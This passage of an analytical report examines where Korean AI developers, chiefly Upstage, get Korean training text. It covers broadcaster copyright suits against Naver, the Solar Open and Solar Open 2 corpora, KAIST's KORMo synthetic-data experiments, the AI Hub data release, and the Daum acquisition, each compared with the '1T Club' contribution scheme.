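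The government's reforms have moved slowly. In February it issued a guide to fair use in AI training. Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* reports that the guide treats uses that replace the market for the original as infringement. The guide is not binding, and in December the patent attorney 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '꿈꾸던 어른이 되었나요?'* wrote that the government had still gone no further on training. The culture ministry had planned to prepare a revision of the Copyright Act by mid-2026 and to publish standard contracts for training data by the third quarter. 이 (2026), in *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최*, reports that the ministry scheduled a public hearing on the contracts for 26 November and now intends to issue them by the end of the year.

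A court may settle more than the ministry has. In January 2025 the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver for training its HyperCLOVA models on their news without permission. They also sued OpenAI in February 2026. Yoo (2026) reports in *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims* that Naver relies on fair use and on its content-sharing contracts with the broadcasters. MLex's *Naver's pre-ChatGPT AI disclosures disputed in South Korean copyright trial* reports that Naver also says it told them of its plans in 2018 and 2020. A club contributor would be in a clearer position because it would have agreed to training from the start.

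Hearings in the three terrestrial broadcasters' lawsuit against Naver ended on 1 December 2026, and the court will rule on 4 February 2027 (이, 2026, *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고*). The ruling will be the first in Korea on whether an AI company may train on a news organisation's work. The broadcasters put their losses at 41 to 47.7 billion won, based on what the news cost to produce and a 2025 study of how to price news for AI.

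At an α of 10%, Upstage would need 410 billion won in revenue to pay the lower figure, even if the three broadcasters were the only contributors. If they held a tenth of the pool, it would need 4.1 trillion won. The claim is a poor guide to a market price because it covers past use of a large archive, and claimants tend to ask for more than they would accept in a negotiation. But if the court awards even a small part of it, news publishers will have reason to hold out for more than the formula is likely to pay them. If the court accepts Naver's fair-use defence, Upstage will have less reason to pay for text it can already get.

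## Solar Open and the 2026 data release: where Upstage's Korean text came from

By January 2026 Upstage had pre-trained its own large model, Solar Open, on slightly more Korean text than the 1T Club had aimed to collect. The *Solar Open Technical Report* lists openly licensed datasets, specialist documents, PDFs, and synthetic data (text written by a language model) as sources of the training text, but does not mention the club.

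### The Solar Open corpus

Upstage still named the scarcity of Korean text as its main problem, and supported this with better figures than in 2023. Korean makes up 0.8% of indexed web content and ranks 17th by size in FineWeb 2, a public collection of web text in many languages. The corpus contained 19.7 trillion tokens (the rounded figures below add up to slightly more).

| Part of the corpus | Tokens | Share |
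|---|---|---|
| General English | 13.0 trillion | 66% |
| Mathematics and code | 3.7 trillion | 19% |
| General Korean | 1.1 trillion | 6% |
| Japanese | 0.8 trillion | 4% |
| Other languages | 0.8 trillion | 4% |
| Finance, medicine and law | 0.4 trillion | 2% |

Upstage used every openly licensed dataset it could get. It also selected 0.4 trillion tokens of specialist text in Korean and English, and extracted another 0.4 trillion from PDFs. Its earlier model Solar Pro 2 and several open models generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If the last three sources don't overlap, they total 5.3 trillion tokens, and the rest of the corpus, nearly three quarters, came from open datasets.

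Training moved from noisy to cleaner text, while the synthetic share rose from 10% to a peak of 64%. The last 1.5 trillion tokens included 0.5 trillion of "manually curated Korean content". Upstage's staff must have chosen collections rather than individual documents, because reading that much would take one person more than 5,000 years of full-time work.

Text from the club would have fitted best in this last phase. Upstage might have included some without mentioning it, but twenty partners giving the minimum would have supplied only about 1% of the curated Korean text. The report credits no newspaper or book publisher. It acknowledges NIA, a club member, but for a government data grant. The club's omission is noticeable because Amazon had credited it by name for Solar Mini and Solar Pro in 2024.

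Upstage does not state how much of the 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean is synthetic, so the figures don't show whether it ever gathered a trillion Korean tokens written by people. At one point it describes all 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens as Korean, but this is probably a mistake, because it could only be true if most of the mathematics and code were in Korean too.

How much text a trillion tokens represents also depends on the tokenizer. Upstage built its tokenizer to handle Korean efficiently, and according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tokenizers of global models use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text. With those tokenizers, Solar Open's general Korean text would come to 1.3 to 2.1 trillion tokens. Upstage never announced which tokenizer it would use to measure the club's progress.

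### Solar Open 2 and the need for a trillion tokens

Upstage published the report on Solar Open 2 in July 2026. The model has 250 billion parameters, up from its predecessor's 102 billion, but Upstage trained it on fewer tokens, about 12 trillion in all. Upstage started with a pool of 20 trillion tokens that it had already cleaned once. It scored each dataset for quality and removed exact copies and passages that repeated the same content in other words, leaving 10 trillion to train on. It then trained again on the best trillion of these. The last 0.9 trillion tokens combined even more strictly filtered text with long documents and examples of reasoning and agent work.

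The 10-trillion-token mix was 40% real text and 60% synthetic, and more than 80% of it was English. That leaves less than 2 trillion tokens for all other languages. Upstage does not give Korean's share. Even if Korean was the only other language, the mix contained less than 0.8 trillion tokens of human-written Korean, assuming Korean had the same ratio of real to synthetic text as the whole, which it may not have.

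Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 on nine Korean tests that Upstage ran, compared with 67.0 for Solar Open. Half of that gain came from one test of office work, where the score rose from 3.4 to 86.8. The score rose from 78.9 to 90.7 on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, but only from 73.3 to 73.8 on HAE-RAE, another test of Korean knowledge.

Upstage also compared the two data recipes by training a smaller model on 300 billion tokens of each. The new recipe did better on every group of tests, and Korean mathematics had one of the largest gains, about 20 percentage points. The comparison shows that choosing text well can improve a model's Korean scores without using more text, but the recipes differ in several ways, so it does not show which change mattered.

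All this weakens the idea that a strong Korean model needs a trillion human-written Korean tokens. A model can learn arithmetic, programming and much general knowledge from English and then use them in Korean. It needs Korean text to learn the language itself and subjects that people have mostly written about in Korean. As further evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 84.9 on the same Korean tests, half a point behind Solar Open 2.

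The evidence has gaps, though. Upstage did not run the obvious test, which is to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of human-written Korean. Solar Open 2 also inherited 2.3% of its parameters from Solar Open, including those that represent individual tokens, so it benefited from some of the Korean its predecessor was trained on.

### KORMo's experiments with synthetic Korean

The most detailed public experiments are in *KORMo* (2025), by a team mainly at KAIST, a Korean science university. The team built a Korean and English model with 10.8 billion parameters and released its training data. *KORMo* reports that 68.74% of the Korean text was synthetic. It lists about 97 billion synthetic Korean tokens and 48 billion from the web and public collections.

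By 2025 anyone could download about a trillion tokens of Korean text, but a careful developer might discard nearly all of it. The team had gathered about 1.09 trillion tokens of Korean from public datasets and recent web crawls, and used only 42.5 billion of them, or 4%. Removing duplicates alone eliminated about 70% of the Korean corpus, because the public datasets overlap heavily. In small test runs, strict deduplication gave slightly better Korean scores than lenient deduplication in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

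To test whether synthetic text harms a model, the team trained small models (1.3 billion parameters) on 60 billion tokens each. One trained only on web text averaged 43.4 on a set of standard tests, and another trained only on synthetic text averaged 45.6. With a different way of separating documents during training, the scores were 44.5 and 45.7. Synthetic text did not make training less stable either.

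These runs were in English, however, which has better tests. The synthetic text was also a model's rewrite of high-quality web pages, so people had supplied most of the content. The result suggests that a small model can learn more from a good rewrite than from an ordinary web page, but it does not show that a model can do without human writing.

For Korean, the team trained the small model on 4 billion tokens from each of its synthetic datasets. Most of these datasets gave better results than ordinary Korean web text. This test is closer to Upstage's situation, but 4 billion tokens is a very short training run.

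In a failed run of the full model, Upstage took all its synthetic Korean for the second stage of pre-training from one dataset, written by a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. English scores became unstable and Korean scores fell back to the level of early training. The problem went away after the team switched to several generating models and a wider range of prompts and source texts. Upstage attributes the failure to the repetition of one model's errors and the narrow range of prompts, though one failed run isn't enough to separate the two causes.

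### What synthetic text may miss

KORMo's synthetic Korean mostly began as English. For the largest dataset, 41.7 billion tokens, the team took English prompts and added an instruction to answer in Korean. A model trained on a Korean rewrite of an American page about renting a flat will learn the vocabulary, but not *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. The team recognised the danger of importing "Anglocentric cultural contexts" and wrote some prompts that asked for Korean settings, but the generating model could only add what it had learned about Korea in training.

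It can't provide information about recent events either. The public Korean web datasets the team used stop in 2023, so the team extracted newer pages from web crawls made between March and May 2025. These yielded only 6.2 billion tokens after filtering. A newspaper's current output would therefore be worth much more to a developer than its share of a trillion-token corpus suggests.

The KORMo team also trained several automatic filters to recognise good Korean. Those trained mainly on edited human text selected better training data than those trained on a larger share of synthetic text. The team still used synthetic text because it could not find enough good Korean on the web.

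Upstage seems to have reached a similar compromise. It saved curated Korean text for the end of Solar Open's pre-training, and for later training it created questions about Korean culture and history by linking existing documents. In July it reported a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2's answer won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek's 26.6%, a much wider gap than on the standard tests. Upstage attributes the largest differences to questions whose right answer depends on Korean norms or on a Korean view of a disputed issue. Upstage was testing its own model, but its explanation of what multiple-choice tests leave out is at least plausible.

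Korean training data was still scarce in November 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* that a joint laboratory of Nvidia and KAIST plans to release at least 1 million Korean training samples in 2027. The laboratory is part of a five-year, $300 million collaboration. Kim Hyun-woo, who heads the laboratory, said that good Korean training data remained limited compared with English and Chinese data. Existing datasets often rely on translation, and AI-generated Korean can sound unnatural.

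The laboratory will generate documents and filter them for accuracy, variety and duplication. "Generating the data itself isn't the problem," Kim Hyun-woo said, adding that selecting it takes much more effort. He cautioned that the first million samples would not close the gap. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total a billion tokens, a thousandth of the club's target. Unlike the club, which saw the shortage mainly as one of volume, the laboratory is treating it as a problem of quality.

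### A trillion tokens on AI Hub

On 27 August 2026 the science ministry released training data from five teams in its project to build Korean foundation models. *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방* (김, 2026) reports that the 29 datasets total about 1.56 trillion tokens and are available on AI Hub. Upstage supplied a trillion tokens of pre-training data and 500,000 examples for later training. The other teams were Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and some of their data was video or speech.

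Upstage's trillion tokens may not be the trillion that the 1T Club set out to collect. Neither 김 nor Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) reports that they are all Korean or that people wrote them, and most of Solar Open's own corpus was English.

The government paid for the data from a 2025 budget of 15 billion won, about $11 million. In return, each team had to release at least half of what it built with the money. Upstage chose to release everything that passed checks by NIA and a telecommunications standards body. They tested the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and left out anything with licence restrictions. Korean nationals can download the data for free, but they must apply to use some of it in a secure online environment.

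The budget was small for buying text. Even if all of it had gone to Upstage's trillion tokens, it would have paid only 15,000 won per million tokens. At that rate, the Chosun Ilbo's 105 years of articles would have cost less than 60 million won, or about $44,000. The three broadcasters suing Naver estimate their losses at around three times the entire budget. Most of the trillion tokens are therefore unlikely to be journalism or books licensed at close to the prices their owners want.

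The release can't show whether club text went into Solar Open. Upstage had promised contributors that it would use their data only for training, so publishing it would have broken that promise. Any club text should have been left out of the release.

### Daum

Upstage also bought a source of Korean text. In 2026 it acquired AXZ, which operates the portal Daum, from the internet company Kakao, Electronic Times reported. Sung Kim said at a media event on 16 June that the deal would help connect "a powerful AI model, agents and a platform used by everyone" (Lee, 2026, *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push*). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps. According to Newsway, the aim was to gain many users and increase their use of Upstage's AI.

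In this coverage, AXZ's chief executive, Lee Geon-soo, made the remarks about Daum's data, not Kim. Lee described Daum's news, dictionaries and user-written databases as exactly the sort of data that AI services now need. He said the news archive goes back about 36 years and grows by 30,000 to 50,000 articles a day.

At 300 words an article, that is 3.3 to 5.5 billion words a year. If Daum had added articles at this rate for all 36 years, which it surely did not, the archive would contain roughly 240 to 590 billion tokens. Many of the articles would be duplicates, since newspapers print the same agency reports. Still, Daum could be a far larger source than any single newspaper, and its users' posts are a kind of text the club was unlikely to get by appealing to publishers.

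Newspapers supply most of Daum's news, and the portal's permission to display an article may not include permission to train a model on it. Naver is defending a similar arrangement in court. Whether users' posts can be used for training depends on the terms those users accepted. Lee Geon-soo announced AI search features built on Daum's data. These could show users a summary or a link without Upstage using the underlying text in pre-training.

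Daum's text probably came too late for Solar Open 2 in any case, since Upstage published that report about a month after the event. In it, Upstage thanks AXZ among partners that helped with expertise, evaluation and adoption, and another company, Flitto, for building large training datasets. This report doesn't mention the 1T Club either.

### The request for public data

In September 2026 Upstage asked the government for help with its "AI for All" project, a programme to bring Korean AI services to the public. Edaily reported that the company wanted the government to open public data to domestic consortia first, so that Korean AI agents could compete better. Upstage asked for access through APIs or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

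That kind of access mainly helps an agent look things up while it works, such as a current regulation or a bus timetable. It addresses out-of-date knowledge, which more pre-training text fixes only until the information changes again. It also differs from AI Hub, where every Korean developer gets the same data. Priority access would give selected consortia a head start with information that taxpayers had already funded, so the government would need a good reason to choose it over opening the data to everyone at once.

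### Comparing these routes with the club

Each alternative avoids the club's slowest step, persuading many owners to hand over their text. Synthetic text requires computing power but no negotiation with publishers. Public funding pays for the work, but Upstage must share at least half of the results with its competitors. Buying a portal gives Upstage control over a large archive in a single transaction, subject to any limits on the rights to its contents.

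Writers and publishers do worse under these arrangements than under the 1T Club. When a model generates training text, nobody pays the people whose work it was trained on. Public money goes to the developers who assemble the data, and when a company buys a portal, the money goes to the previous owner. The club at least offered continuing payments to whoever supplied the text, though Upstage's formula might have made them very small.

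The alternatives are weakest for recent, carefully edited Korean. Language models can't be used to generate this morning's news, AI Hub leaves out restricted text, and Daum depends on articles that other companies own. A club could still be useful for collecting such text, but it would need billions of tokens, not a trillion. Each partner would also get a larger share of a smaller pool. With the invented revenue used earlier, a partner with 300 million tokens would receive 1.5 million won a year from a pool of 20 billion tokens, compared with 30,000 won from a pool of a trillion.
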